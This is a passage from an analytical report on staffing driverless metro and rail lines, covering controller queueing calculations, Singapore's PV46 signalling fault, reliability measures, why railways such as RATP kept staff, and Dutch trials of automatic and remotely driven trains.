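Current figures for each job are harder to find. Metro Service's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 876 employees, up from 716 a year earlier, but this includes staff for a new light railway, which has drivers. The company averaged 569 employees in 2022, before most of the recruitment for the light railway. By then it ran four metro lines, and its total also includes managers and office staff, so that total isn't comparable with the 2014 count.

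### The Imperial College study

In *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (2015), an Imperial College London study, Cohen, Barron and colleagues found that unattended operation could reduce staff numbers by 30% to 70%. They analysed data from 23 lines, collected through questionnaires and interviews with metros in two benchmarking groups.

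According to Community of Metros' *Research*, the researchers compared lines of different sizes by measuring operational staff relative to the number of stations and trains in service. An article reproduced on SkyriseCities (2020), a forum about cities, says lines with staff at stations but not on trains had 30% fewer people per station and train than fully staffed lines. Unattended lines without that station staffing had 70% fewer.

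Much of the larger saving may therefore come from removing station staff, which a metro can also do on a line with drivers. The 30% figure is probably a better estimate of what a metro saves by taking staff off its trains.

The range, from 30% to 70% fewer staff, is also very wide. Copenhagen had about 120 control-room staff and stewards in 2014, so a conventional line of the same size would need about 170 people at the low end of the range and 400 at the high end.

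The study compared different lines, so some of the savings could come from newer equipment or better station design. The metros supplied their own figures, and a count of operational staff may leave out technicians. Copenhagen had as many technicians as stewards. Cohen and colleagues called the evidence scarce and wanted larger data sets before any statistical analysis.

Some metros pay staff on unattended lines more, so wages don't fall as much as staff numbers. Seven metros reported that lines capable of unattended running cost more to build. Two had estimated an annual return of 10% to 15% on the extra investment.

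The limited data suggested that automated lines were more reliable. Community of Metros agreed in 2016, when 15 of its members were planning or running such lines, but it also found that incidents could be harder to manage than on a conventional line. A line that usually needs fewer staff can still have too few during an incident.

### A queueing example

A few controllers can look after many trains because separate faults rarely happen at the same moment. Telephone engineers similarly had to work out how many operators their callers needed, and their formula, Erlang C, gives the chance that a new call has to wait.

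This example uses Copenhagen's 2014 fleet size of 34 trains. It assumes that each train needs a controller's help once every 50 hours on average, a call takes ten minutes on average, and two controllers are free to take calls.

The trains make 34 ÷ 50 = 0.68 calls an hour. At a sixth of an hour each, they create 0.113 hours of work every hour. Call this amount *a* and the number of controllers *c*. The chance that a new call finds every controller busy is:

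P(wait) = W ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + W)

where W = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c−a)

With two controllers, W is 0.0068 and the chance of waiting is 0.6%. On a line that runs day and night, about one call every ten days would have to wait.

Now suppose that one control room runs ten such lines, with 340 trains. There is ten times as much work, but five controllers can provide almost the same service:

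| | 34 trains | 340 trains |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers taking calls | 2 | 5 |
| Trains per controller | 17 | 68 |
| Calls per hour | 0.68 | 6.8 |
| Share of time each controller is busy | 6% | 23% |
| Calls that wait | 0.61% | 0.65% |

Ten separate control rooms would need 20 controllers in total. In the shared room, a second call from one line can go to a controller who would otherwise be waiting for a call from another line.

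Judging by SkyTrain's record, one call every 50 hours seems a reasonable assumption, at least for an older line. SkyTrain ran 40 to 58 trains for 22 hours a day and had about 450 track intrusion alarms a month, or one for every 59 to 85 hours of train operation. These alarms caused only about half of all delays, according to McNeil Management Services. A newer line with better detectors might need much less help.

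The formula assumes that calls arrive independently and at a steady average rate, and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution. The rate probably isn't steady, since more passengers get caught in doors at rush hour. A railway could allow for this by using its peak rate, but it can't correct as easily for calls that don't arrive independently.

### Why trains per controller misleads

In the example, pooling raises the number of trains per controller fourfold, from 17 to 68, because a controller can answer a call from any line. The trains still need stewards close enough to reach them, since a steward can't cross the city in ten minutes.

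Suppose each of the ten lines needs seven stewards on duty, about as many as Copenhagen's stations required. With separate control rooms, the ten lines have 70 stewards and 20 controllers on duty, or 90 people. With a shared room, they have 70 stewards and five controllers, or 75 people. The total falls by only 17%, although each controller is responsible for four times as many trains.

SkyTrain's staff also grew in proportion to its number of stations. It had about 300 employees and 15 stations in 1986, and about 660 employees and 33 stations in 2014, or about 20 employees per station in both years. Over the same period, the distance its carriages ran each year rose from 43,000 to 68,000 km per employee. Running more trains on the same track takes relatively few extra people, but a longer line needs more people along it.

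This doesn't show that 20 per station was the right number. McNeil Management Services thought SkyTrain had too few frontline staff for a major disruption.

An operator can also raise its ratio of trains to controllers by moving controllers' work to other staff. If attendants start clearing alarms that controllers used to clear with cameras, each controller can handle more trains, but the railway may need more people overall.

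### When one fault stops every train

A common-cause failure is one fault, such as a power cut, that disables many vehicles at once. Suppose a power cut stops every train in the queueing example, and each train needs ten minutes of a controller's time once the power is back.

With 34 trains and two controllers, each controller handles 17 trains and finishes the last one after 170 minutes. With 340 trains and five controllers, each handles 68 and finishes the last one after 680 minutes, or more than 11 hours. Finishing in 170 minutes would take 20 controllers, the number the ten lines had before they shared a control room.

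Pooling therefore reduces the number of staff needed when trains fail separately, but it slows the response when one fault stops many trains at once. The figure of 0.65% of calls waiting doesn't account for this slowdown, because the formula assumes that the power cut can't happen.

The smaller system would need 12 controllers and the larger one 114 to deal with every train within half an hour, which is about when some passengers in Vancouver began walking out. No railway would keep that many controllers on standby for a rare event, so railways have to reduce the number of trains that need individual attention.

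One way to shorten the recovery is to let trains restart by themselves. If 90% of the 340 trains did so, five controllers could deal with the remaining 34 in 70 minutes. SkyTrain's Expo and Millennium Lines lacked this function in 2014. The Georgia Straight's *SkyTrain shutdown review from 20 years ago ignored, expert says* reports that a 1993 review had recommended a more expensive precaution, which was to have attendants on board who could drive during an outage.

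Another way is to keep one fault from stopping every train. If the ten lines have separate power supplies, a power cut stops only 34 trains, and the five pooled controllers finish in 70 minutes. Two controllers assigned only to that line would need 170 minutes. Pooling slows the response only when a fault stops more trains as more lines join the pool.

But a shared control room can fail, as SkyTrain's did in the second shutdown of 2014. Copenhagen has one control room for lines M1 and M2 and another for M3 and M4. The split may exist because the company runs the two pairs under different contracts, but having two rooms should also reduce the chance that a problem in one stops all four lines.

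When many trains stop at once, staff may have only one fault to repair, because metro trains usually can't overtake and one failure can block the rest. *Measuring the service reliability and the passenger experience in frequence-based transport systems* (Cerreto, 2024) reports that a faulty door at Christianshavn station in Copenhagen stopped all trains on 11 March 2024. Once staff had dealt with the door, the trains behind it could presumably move without staff attending to each one.

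A signalling fault can prevent automatic movement on only part of a line. On Singapore's Downtown Line, two sets of signalling equipment lost synchronisation. According to the Land Transport Authority's *Update on Signalling System Fault*, this triggered a speed restriction and a ban on automatic movement between Promenade and Downtown stations. Any train in that stretch needed another way to move.

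### The Circle Line, 2016

In late August 2016, trains on Singapore's Circle Line began losing contact with the signalling and applying their emergency brakes. The Land Transport Authority reported about 200 communication losses between 28 August and 2 September, according to Coconuts' *A train with faulty signalling hardware was the reason behind Circle Line's repeated disruptions*. London Reconnections' *Reconnections' Miscellany* (2025) says the problem affected 60 different trains. Some trains only slowed down, while others stopped between stations, so neither figure is a count of stopped trains.

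The operator ran trains more slowly and less often (Tan, 2016, *Mystery of Circle Line's signalling woes solved, train with faulty signalling hardware to blame*, The Straits Times). Investigators also looked for interference from outside the railway. They took the unprecedented step of suspending mobile phone signals at four stations, but still had no explanation two weeks later (*Mystery Signal Disrupts Singapore Train*, Interference Technology).

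The problem returned in early November. Three data scientists at GovTech, the government's technology agency, spent a Saturday examining the incident records. Accounts by Hackaday's *Catching a Rogue Train with Data* (2016) and GovTech's *Rogue Train along the Circle Line MRT* (2016) describe how they found the cause:

1. They sorted the incidents by time, location and train, but found no pattern.
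2. They plotted the incidents on a Marey chart, which has stations along one axis and time along the other. A moving train appears on it as a sloping line.
3. Some of the incidents fell along a straight line, as they would if the cause was travelling along the railway.
4. They noticed that trains lost contact as another train passed, and used video from stations to identify the passing train. It was a train called PV46.

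Transport authorities tested the idea the next day by putting train PV46 into operation. Faults occurred repeatedly on the line, according to GovTech's *The Passion of Data-driven Policy*, and stopped when the authorities withdrew the train.

PV46's faulty signalling hardware sent out erroneous signals as well as correct ones. The erroneous signals kept nearby trains from communicating with the trackside equipment, so the trains braked, as their fail-safe design required. The authority thought it very likely that PV46 had also caused the August incidents. GovTech credited the data scientists along with officers from the authority, the operator SMRT and the Defence Science and Technology Agency. Tan also reported that the defence agency's engineers had helped solve the problem.

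This was also a shared fault, but unlike a power cut, it stopped trains one after another. The 200 incidents in six days averaged about 33 a day. If each took a controller ten minutes, they would take five and a half hours a day in total, which two controllers could easily handle if the calls were evenly spread.

They would have been bunched together. If trains ran every three minutes in each direction, PV46 would meet an oncoming train every 90 seconds. If one meeting in three caused a stop, a new call would arrive every four and a half minutes. Two controllers who each took ten minutes per call could finish only one every five minutes on average, so the queue would grow as long as PV46 kept running and the other trains kept coming.

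More controllers would have shortened the queue but not removed the cause. Someone dealing with one stopped train at a time would have had little reason to suspect PV46, because the records pointed to the trains that had braked. Finding the cause took people who could compare the incidents.

Khaw (2017) said in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* that the faulty part had been replaced and PV46 was back in service under close supervision. The authority was considering shielding the signalling antennas and adding a backup antenna, because the North East Line used similarly old signalling. Khaw said newer lines had more redundancy against interference.

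### What reliability figures leave out

To staff a control room, a railway needs to know how often its trains require help. Most figures that metros publish measure delays, so they leave out problems that staff solve quickly.

Singapore's main measure of rail reliability is the average distance that trains run between delays of more than five minutes. The Land Transport Authority's *Performance of Rail Service Reliability* (2026) puts the provisional 2025 figure at 1.606 million train-kilometres for all the main metro lines except the Thomson-East Coast Line. Those lines ran about 40 million train-kilometres that year, which implies 25 delays of more than five minutes. Seven of them lasted more than half an hour.

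If a controller restarts a train after four minutes, the incident doesn't count. That is reasonable for a measure of what passengers experience, but a line with hundreds of quick interventions can score the same as a line with none.

The number of missing interventions could be very large. At an average speed of 40 km/h, 40 million train-kilometres takes a million hours. If trains needed help once every 50 hours, as in the queueing example, controllers would take 20,000 calls a year, and the published figure would include 25 of them. The real number of calls could be much lower, but we can't tell from the delay figures.

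The measure also counts every delay over five minutes as one failure, regardless of its length or how many passengers it affects. In August 2025, one delay on the North East Line affected more than 50,000 passengers, nearly 10% of the line's daily total, while another on the Downtown Line affected fewer than 5,000. The authority acknowledges this limitation and separately publishes the longer delays and estimates of the passengers affected.

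The figures for single lines are also volatile because failures are so rare. The North East Line's average distance between delays fell from 4.26 million kilometres in July 2025 to 2.14 million in August, which implies that its delays over the previous 12 months had risen from one to two.

Copenhagen's metro measures punctuality by dividing the day into three-minute intervals and comparing the number of departures in each with the number planned, according to Metro Service's *Passenger satisfaction operational stability*. The target is 98%. Cerreto, who works for the public owner of the metro, points out that this measure ignores how long journeys between stations take. Trains could run very slowly between stations with little effect on the score, as long as they kept leaving at the right intervals.

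Counts of late trains can understate a major disruption, because the metro cancels trips or runs shuttles on part of the line, and trips that don't run aren't counted as late. Cerreto compared weekday afternoons on lines M1 and M2 in the first half of 2024. The afternoon of 15 April, with technical faults and repeated shutdowns, was the worst by nearly every measure but had the fewest unpunctual trips.

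An average can also improve while the worst delays get longer. SkyTrain counts a train as on time if it runs within two minutes of its planned interval:

| SkyTrain | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| On-time performance | 93.6% | 94.7% |
| Delays of more than 10 minutes | 173 | 207 |
| Average length of those delays | 15.9 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

The last two rows suggest that the railway did not need fewer attendants, since a delay of that length is more likely to need someone at the train. A manager looking only at the first row might conclude the opposite. To decide how many people to keep on duty, the railway would also need a log of each staff intervention, how long it took, and how many other trains needed help then.

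## Why railways removed the driver but kept people

Removing drivers saves money and makes it easier to run extra trains at short notice. RATP expected both benefits when it converted Line 1 in Paris, according to *Automation of Paris' oldest metro line* (Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues, 2012). RATP forecast that peak capacity would rise by about 10%, each kilometre a carriage runs would cost 30% less, and arranging extra service for an unexpected event would take an hour instead of three months.

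The extra flexibility was useful before RATP had finished the conversion. When an incident disrupted the busy RER A line on 9 January 2012, Line 1 ran 32 trains that evening instead of the planned 16, according to Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012). By then up to 17 trains could run at once without drivers.

These benefits explain why railways removed drivers, but not why they still pay people to go to stopped trains. Engineers may have been unable to automate the response to emergencies, or leaving a train waiting may cost too much. Regulators, passengers and unions may also have wanted staff to stay.

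### What engineers could specify

Driving a train from one platform to the next is repetitive, and engineers could list nearly everything it involves. RATP wanted Line 1's system to be better than a driver "in all fields", so it had to analyse every safety task drivers performed. Fourtune and colleagues count more than 165 risks that the project resolved. For example, someone could get trapped between the platform doors and the train, so the project used detectors to check the gap. Drivers also needed a safe way to walk through sidings where automatic trains were moving.

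No list could cover everything, so RATP also decided what should happen when the system couldn't interpret a situation. The train makes an emergency stop. If control-room staff are in doubt, they cut the power, then lift the safety restrictions one at a time under the railway's rules.

Île-de-France Mobilités also describes how RATP dealt with new kinds of incident on Line 1. Staff and engineers worked out the causes together, and operating staff followed temporary restrictions while the supplier changed the software. RATP tested the changes at night or on Sunday mornings. The restrictions put the burden on operating staff and sometimes caused tension.

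This supports the idea that people deal with what designers did not foresee. But attendants also do a lot of work that designers could easily foresee, such as checking the track after a false alarm or freeing a trapped bag. Railways often keep attendants because the equipment can't do a simple physical job. The difficulty of specifying emergencies in advance better explains why railways keep controllers.

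### What a quicker recovery is worth

On Line 14 in Paris, the supervisor nearest a failed train had to hurry through the tunnel and drive it by hand. Some people called these supervisors *galopeurs*, or gallopers, and Dunant said there were unofficial records for the fastest time. Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1* reports that RATP placed recovery teams every four or five stations during Line 1's conversion.

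A rough calculation shows what this speed is worth. In 2008, Line 14 carried 25,000 to 30,000 passengers in the busiest hour from Gare de Lyon to Châtelet. If a failed train blocked that stretch, and an attendant on board cut the blockage from the 26 minutes in the earlier example to 18, passengers would save about 1,200 hours in total, assuming 25,000 passengers an hour. At €15 an hour, that time is worth about €18,000.

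Suppose an equally busy line runs 45 trains, the number RATP planned for Line 1, and puts someone on each train during the weekday peaks. If one employee covers both peaks on each train and costs €50,000 a year, the staff cost €2.25 million a year. The line would need more than 120 of these failures a year, or about one every two weekdays, for the value of the time saved to cover that cost. A line that fails that often should probably spend the money on better trains first.

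The wage and the value of time are assumptions, but even at €30 an hour, the line would need about 60 such failures a year. A few recovery teams cost much less and still avoid the longest walks. The calculation leaves out the rare stoppage in which passengers walk onto the track, as in Vancouver. An attendant who prevents that could save hours of delay across the whole line.

RATP expected automation to cut the share of service Line 1 lost each year from 2.5% to under 0.5%, which would leave less delay for attendants to prevent. RATP Group's *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2026), a promotional brochure, reports that regularity rose from 79% to 98% after automation, apparently on Line 1.

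That improvement may be overstated. Line 1 delivered 91.5% of its planned peak service in 2011, and peak performance fell to 79% that November, when the first automatic trains began running alongside those with drivers. If the brochure's earlier figure comes from the changeover, it understates how well the line ran with drivers. The brochure's figures may also use a different measure.

### At least as good as a driver

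The Office of Rail and Road lets each railway decide how to make a driverless line as safe as one with drivers. It also expects any equipment that takes over a person's job to do it at least as safely.

French law has a similar principle, GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*), which requires a new or substantially changed metro to be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. A railway could therefore offset a slower evacuation with the safety gained from platform doors. RATP's requirement for Line 1 was stricter because the system had to perform every safety task better than the driver. The British guidance also rules out that trade-off by requiring evacuation to be as effective as with staff on board.

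Neither the British guidance nor the French principle requires staff to travel on the train. A railway could in theory do without attendants if it had another way to get passengers out safely, but it is easier to prove that nothing has got worse if someone can still reach the train. Under the British guidance, passengers must also be able to speak to a controller in an emergency, so the railway still needs controllers.

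The drivers' union ASLEF wanted the British regulator to go further. It argued, in the Office of Rail and Road's *Responses to ORR's January 2022 consultation on draft Goal Setting Principles*, that someone should physically inspect the cause whenever an obstacle detector stops a train at a platform, because cameras have faults and blind spots. It also worried that controllers would have too much to do if they had to respond to incidents, drive trains remotely and assess problems on the network.

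The final guidance addresses two gaps that ASLEF had pointed out. It sets out what should happen when a train cannot confirm that it is safe to move, and it covers obstacle detection on the way into and out of depots. But it does not require the inspection to be in person, so railways are free to decide where the person should be.

ASLEF has an obvious interest in keeping staff on trains. RSSB, a rail safety body with less at stake, raised a related concern in the same consultation. It warned that passengers might panic and evacuate themselves if there were no one on board to reassure them.

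Regulation probably explains why the remaining staff are hard to remove today, but it explains less well why they were there in the first place. Britain published its guidance in 2024, more than forty years after Lille's metro opened. By then, operators elsewhere had long been sending staff to stopped trains.

### What passengers say they want

*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 519 people in 23 European countries. The survey described each grade of automation, from GoA 1 to GoA 4, and asked respondents which they would find most acceptable for their own travel. It also asked whether they would choose a train operated by a human or an autonomous one.

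| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Most acceptable grade | GoA 1: 10%; GoA 2: 36%; GoA 3: 47%; GoA 4: 7% |
| Preferred type of train | Either: 53%; human-operated: 35%; autonomous: 12% |

Although more than half did not mind whether a person or a machine operated the train, 93% chose a grade with staff on board. Many of them seem to want someone on the train, whether or not that person drives.

The survey asked which grade was most acceptable, so someone who chose GoA 3 might still be willing to use a GoA 4 train. Dressler and colleagues nevertheless interpret the 7% as the share of people who accept unattended trains. The respondents were also not a random sample of Europeans. Some volunteered through social media, others came from a paid panel, and nearly half lived in southern Europe.

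Other answers also suggest that people care about having staff nearby. On a five-point scale, the importance of staff on board averaged 3.81, while general apprehension about autonomous trains averaged a neutral 3. Cybersecurity averaged 3.55, although the report calls it the main concern. People who were more open to remote help were more likely to support autonomous trains, so a good link to the control centre may replace some of what passengers want from an attendant.

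Dressler and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar results. In an online survey by Cogan and colleagues in 2022, 53% preferred GoA 3 and 13% preferred GoA 4. In a survey of Sydney residents before the city's driverless metro opened, about 60% wanted to keep a driver's cab even on a train that did not need one. Across the studies Dressler and colleagues reviewed, passengers worried about being left alone during an assault or an illness, and did not trust remote staff to help.

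People may not act as they say they would in surveys. Line 14 is heavily used even though its trains carry no staff. In a 2024 survey cited by RATP Group, 96.5% of Line 14 passengers were satisfied with its punctuality. Line 1 received 43 complaints in November and December 2011, its first two months with automatic trains in passenger service, against an average of about 30 a month earlier that year. Most of its trains still had drivers then, so the complaint figures are weak evidence of how passengers felt about unattended trains.

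People who need to get to work may use a train they don't much like, so a full train shows only that they tolerate it. RATP responded on Line 1 by putting more staff in stations, information staff in the control room and call buttons on the trains. That gave passengers more human contact without an attendant on every train.

### Where Line 1's drivers went

Line 1 had about 250 drivers, according to Rail Engineer, or about 300 by Dunant's estimate. RATP began talks with the unions in 2007 and signed an agreement that year. Fourtune and colleagues describe resolving these issues as a condition of the project. The main options for drivers were:

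- moving to another line
- staying on Line 1 until the conversion was complete and then retiring
- retraining for a more senior job in the control centre or stations

In February 2012, 95% of the drivers still on Line 1 had qualified recently. They were to move to other lines as the automatic trains arrived. Most of the experienced drivers seem to have already left, and RATP seems to have replaced them with new drivers who could start their careers there.

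RATP also added 42 supervisors and 16 line assistants to the staff who dealt with problems along the line. Newly qualified supervisors had 144 days of training for the change, and experienced ones had 111. The whole process took three agreements and two amendments.

On Line 14, drivers who became supervisors moved up to a management grade, a decision that Dunant credited with helping the rest of the metro accept the line. RATP could offer the remaining drivers work elsewhere because its services were growing. It had already abolished several jobs, including those of bus conductors and ticket punchers, while its workforce grew from about 30,000 to 45,000.

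The agreements probably influenced who got the remaining jobs and how smoothly the change went, but they do not explain why those jobs existed. The 58 supervisors and assistants were fewer than a quarter of the former drivers, so RATP was not keeping everyone on to satisfy the unions. Copenhagen's metro was new and had no drivers to protect, yet it still hired stewards.

RATP also still depended on its staff. If half the drivers on a conventional line strike, about half the trains can run. An automatic line can run a full service with a few supervisors, but if nearly all of them strike, the whole line stops. Dunant said this had happened on other automatic networks. None of Line 14's supervisors went on strike in 2007, which he attributed mainly to good relations between staff and management.

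### When the attendant stays

RTSC, a railway research centre at Imperial College London, introduced the term "attended GoA 4" in a study of staffing to describe lines that could run unattended but have staff on every train. The official grades are based on the assumption that anyone working on a train is needed to operate it, as on London's Docklands Light Railway, where attendants close the doors. But RTSC found that some metros had staff on board for other reasons, such as customer service.

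An attendant's presence therefore doesn't prove that the train would be unsafe without one. If the train leaves even when the attendant fails to turn up, the railway does not consider the attendant necessary for normal running. The attendant may still be valuable when something goes wrong, as Singapore's rovers are when a train fails.

Keeping an attendant on every train can cancel out much of the savings from automation. Rambøll/Parsons' *Reorganisation of the S-bane for Driverless Operation* (2017) examined the case for automating Copenhagen's suburban railway. The plan would cut operating staff by 90% and keep a few stewards for service tasks. Retirements and transfers could make dismissals unnecessary, according to the report.

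With no change in the level of service, they valued the staff savings at DKK 3.36 billion over 30 years and the project's net gain at DKK 1.31 billion. If keeping more staff used up 39% of the savings, that gain would disappear. With the increased service they also studied, losing 9% of the savings would be enough. The case for removing the driver may therefore depend on not replacing most drivers with attendants.

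Some driverless metros have taken staff off their trains over time, and one has added staff. Copenhagen's metro moved its stewards from the trains and spread them along the line as reliability improved. Budapest's Line 4 had attendants on its trains for the first year. Singapore's North East Line added staff years after it opened.

Copenhagen's later punctuality suggests that a reliable metro can run well with its staff along the line. Moving them there may still have slowed recoveries, which better trains could have hidden. In Budapest, attendants would have been useful both because the equipment was new and because the public was still getting used to it, so their removal does not show which reason mattered more.

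### Safety, recovery and acceptance

The evidence is weakest on whether attendants make passengers safer. None of these sources compares injuries on similar unattended lines with and without staff on board. The rules require equal safety, and a trained person could plausibly help in a fire or an assault, but neither point shows how many injuries attendants prevent. Serious accidents are also too rare for a single line's record to settle the question.

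The case that staff speed up recovery is much stronger, but it is a better argument for well-placed recovery teams than for a person on every train.

Surveys show that many people would rather have staff on board, but crowds still use Line 14, whose trains have none. This evidence doesn't show how many passengers a railway would gain by adding attendants, or whether more staff in stations would work as well.

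At peak hours, only every other train on Singapore's North East Line had a rover on board. This was a good opportunity to measure how much time rovers saved, by comparing similar failures on trains with and without one.

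## What happened when unattended trains left the closed track

On an ordinary railway, cars cross the tracks at level crossings, people can often get onto the line, and few platforms have doors. But the trains still run on rails and signals control their movement, so it is a useful halfway case between a metro and a street. Several European railways have begun testing ways to move trains there without a driver on board, mostly with empty trains.

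### The trial between Hengelo and Enschede

Between June and September 2025, the Dutch passenger operator NS tested an automatic train between Hengelo and Enschede. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 automatic runs covering about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes.

NS wants to move empty trains between stations and the yards where they park without sending a driver to each one. The trial tested whether equipment that had worked in the laboratory would also work on a real train, among other passenger and freight trains. CAF, which built the train, added cameras, satellite positioning and software that could carry out a list of tasks, such as driving to a platform, coupling to another train and shutting down.

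The line is 8 km long, with two tracks and a speed limit of 125 km/h. Its three level crossings close automatically but are not connected to the signals, so a car stuck on the tracks would not turn a signal red.

NS ran the trial in favourable conditions. All the runs were in daylight and mostly in dry weather, with a few spells of light to moderate rain. A safety driver who could take over at any time travelled on the train with a supervisor and a test leader. NS left out emergencies, equipment failures on the train and faults in the track or signals, so the trial provides little evidence about the situations that metros keep staff to handle.

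The first week went badly. Several new systems had to work together, which made faults hard to trace, and maintenance work kept changing the track layout that the train's digital map described. The safety driver had to step in for several reasons:

- The automatic train's timetable did not match those of other trains.
- The train lost track of its position.
- The train would not restart after stopping at the intermediate station.
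- The train did not respond properly as it approached an obstacle.

If a run ended short of its planned destination, the system could not finish it or switch to the cab at the other end. By the second and final week, the train was stable enough to run automatically for a full day. The 49 runs exclude those that staff drove by hand because of technical or operational restrictions, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

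### How far ahead the train could detect a person

The train stopped for anything on the track or within half a metre of it, and slowed for anything up to a metre and a half away. During the runs, it relied on a pair of cameras that together measured distance. In good visibility, the cameras consistently detected a person up to 50 metres away.

Braakman and colleagues calculated how far the train would travel before stopping, allowing one second for the equipment to react and braking at 1.1 m/s². The last row extends their method to the line's speed limit.

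| Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 20 m |
| 34 km/h | 50 m |
| 80 km/h | 247 m |
| 125 km/h | 583 m |

The cameras could therefore protect a person on the track only at speeds up to 34 km/h. Braakman and colleagues give the trial's top speed as 80 km/h in one place and 125 km/h in others. Even at 80 km/h, a train that detected someone 50 metres ahead would still be going about 75 km/h when it reached them.

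Human drivers can't always stop in time either, which is why railways have barriers at crossings and fences beside fast lines. But on a straight line in daylight, a driver can see a stuck car from much more than 50 metres away, so they can brake early and sound the horn.

NS tested how a train moving at 20 km/h in a yard responded to a person, using a mannequin in a reflective vest because yard staff wear them. The train stopped at least 15 metres from obstacles and missed none once engineers had fixed the early faults. A child in dark clothes at dusk would be much harder to detect. On a separate set of images, the detection software missed some distant objects and some people in crowds.

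The train also raised false alarms. It slowed for people standing safely behind the platform line, and on curves it treated trains on the next track as obstacles. These alarms caused shorter delays than the false stops in Copenhagen and Vancouver, because the train often only had to slow down.

Braakman and colleagues suggest adding detectors beside the track at crossings and curves. They also raise the possibility of limiting the train to 30 km/h outside the yards and stations. At that speed, the 8 km would take 16 minutes, whereas the whole journey took 9 to 13 minutes in the trial.

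### Driving from Utrecht

If the automatic system failed, a remote driver could take over from NS's head office in Utrecht, 116 km away. In remote driving, a person elsewhere directly controls traction and brakes using video from the vehicle, whereas in remote assistance the person gives permission or advice and the vehicle controls its own motion.

The Utrecht desk has a lever for power and braking, a horn, a wiper switch and copies of the cab displays. A main screen shows one camera's view, and smaller pictures show the others. Two cameras face forward, one of them zoomed in. Two more show the coupler and the equipment that collects power from the overhead wire, but these switch off above 15 km/h.

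NS had already tested remote driving on its own. Europe's Rail, the EU research partnership that supported the trials, reports 92 remote test runs, all with two test drivers on board for safety (*R2DATO WP38 Presentation Young Spoorcongres 2026*, 2026).

The video reaches the desk over a public mobile network, so the remote driver always sees the track slightly late. In *Analyses of all data collected during the tests*, Albers, Braakman and de Ruiter (2026) compare the delays in NS's tests with those in tests by SBB, the Swiss railway. SBB ran its tests in Zurich in February and March 2024, with 24 people taking turns as remote operators (Europe's Rail, *Results of remotely controlled shunting*, 2026). The distances below are how far a train would travel during each delay.

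| Delay | Where it occurred | Distance at 20 km/h | Distance at 125 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | Upper end of the usual range at NS | 1 m | 7 m |
| 0.75 seconds | Upper end of the range at SBB | 4 m | 26 m |
| 1.2 seconds | Occasional peaks at NS | 7 m | 42 m |
| 2 seconds | NS's limit, beyond which the train brakes | 11 m | 69 m |

The remote driver's reaction time adds to these distances. SBB's researchers found that drivers have more trouble with a changing delay than with a long one, because they can get used to a constant delay.

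### When the link drops

If the delay exceeded two seconds, NS's train applied its full service brake until it stopped. SBB's locomotive cut its power after one second without a connection and braked after three.

NS's limit was rarely exceeded, but a music festival with 17,500 visitors near the line overloaded the network. Passing double-decker trains full of rush-hour passengers also affected the connection. This is a serious weakness in a fallback system, because passengers on a stopped train are likely to use their phones just when the remote driver needs the network. A local overload could also stop several remotely driven trains at once, as a power cut would.

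Dirt on a camera can make video unusable even when the connection is good. Some of NS's cameras were behind the windscreen, which the wipers could clean, but the coupler camera was outside and collected dirt. Albers and colleagues recommend that future systems continuously check whether the cameras are clean.

### Taking over and handing back

In the Dutch trial, control passed to the remote driver in this order:

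1. The remote driver braked, or the train braked by itself because it no longer met the conditions for automatic running.
2. The train came to a stop.
3. The remote driver switched the desk from supervision to driving.
4. The remote driver continued the journey by hand.

Waiting for the train to stop gives the remote driver time to work out where it is and what has gone wrong, and nobody has to take over at speed after watching for a long time.

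In the earlier example, passengers on a metro train that failed at the peak reached a platform after 17 minutes. If a remote driver could have started moving the train after six minutes, passengers would have arrived about ten minutes sooner. But that train's control computers had failed, so the remote controls would have needed a separate way to reach the motors and brakes. The Dutch trial did not test this.

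Funke, Haber and colleagues (2026) describe in *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving* how the fallback might work in regular service. The remote driver may only need to take an empty passenger train to the nearest station or depot, where local staff would take over. They expect remote drivers of freight trains to keep to a limited speed. One person could supervise several automatic trains, but each remotely driven train would need its own driver.

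NS still needed a driver on board during its remote-driving tests because signallers' safety calls went to the train's radio, and the Utrecht desk could not receive them. Some emergency alerts go to every train in an area, so a railway must make sure they also reach anyone driving those trains remotely. Funke and colleagues consider this essential for removing the driver on board.

### Supervising an automatic train from a distance

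NS also tested a less demanding arrangement, in which the train drove automatically and the remote driver watched for mistakes. The results are in *Results of remotely monitored stabling and bringing a train to the station* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026).

The train's cameras read the signals beside the track, and the remote driver could correct a wrong reading on a keypad. A correction often took several steps, because Dutch signals can combine a colour with a number, and either can flash. The system usually couldn't read a signal reliably until the train was 30 to 40 metres away. At 125 km/h, that left about one second for a correction, which was generally not enough.

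The researchers propose better cameras or a lower speed of 80 to 100 km/h. The lower speed alone would help very little, since a train at 80 km/h still covers 40 metres in 1.8 seconds. Reading the signal from further away would give the person enough time to do the job.

Only two remote drivers took part, and both knew the equipment well. One had to brake for a red signal because the automatic system had not started braking. One of them also said they got distracted more easily when supervising than when driving. Both felt safe, partly because the train would brake if the connection failed. The automatic system braked fairly late, but they had learned from experience that this caused no problems. They were more hesitant about supervising a train that ran close to the permitted speed, especially on slippery track, because the delay left them less time to intervene.

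### French and German work on the driver's controls

A remote driver loses physical cues as well as a clear view. For *Remote control desk in Industry 4.0 for train driver*, Michel, Richard and Berdal (2024) observed nine French drivers for about 13 hours in total. The drivers judged their speed largely from the passing scenery and the noise, and looked at the speedometer only to check. A remote driver would also miss the smell of a fire and the jolt of bad track.

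The researchers are designing a desk for three jobs: moving empty trains between stations and maintenance centres, moving them within those centres, and recovering a GoA 4 train that has stopped and can't continue automatically, possibly with passengers on board. Their ideas include playing sound from the train and making the power lever harder to move when the train's speed is far from what the driver requested. They proposed these ideas before the desk had been tested, so the study shows what drivers might need but doesn't measure how well they could recover a train.

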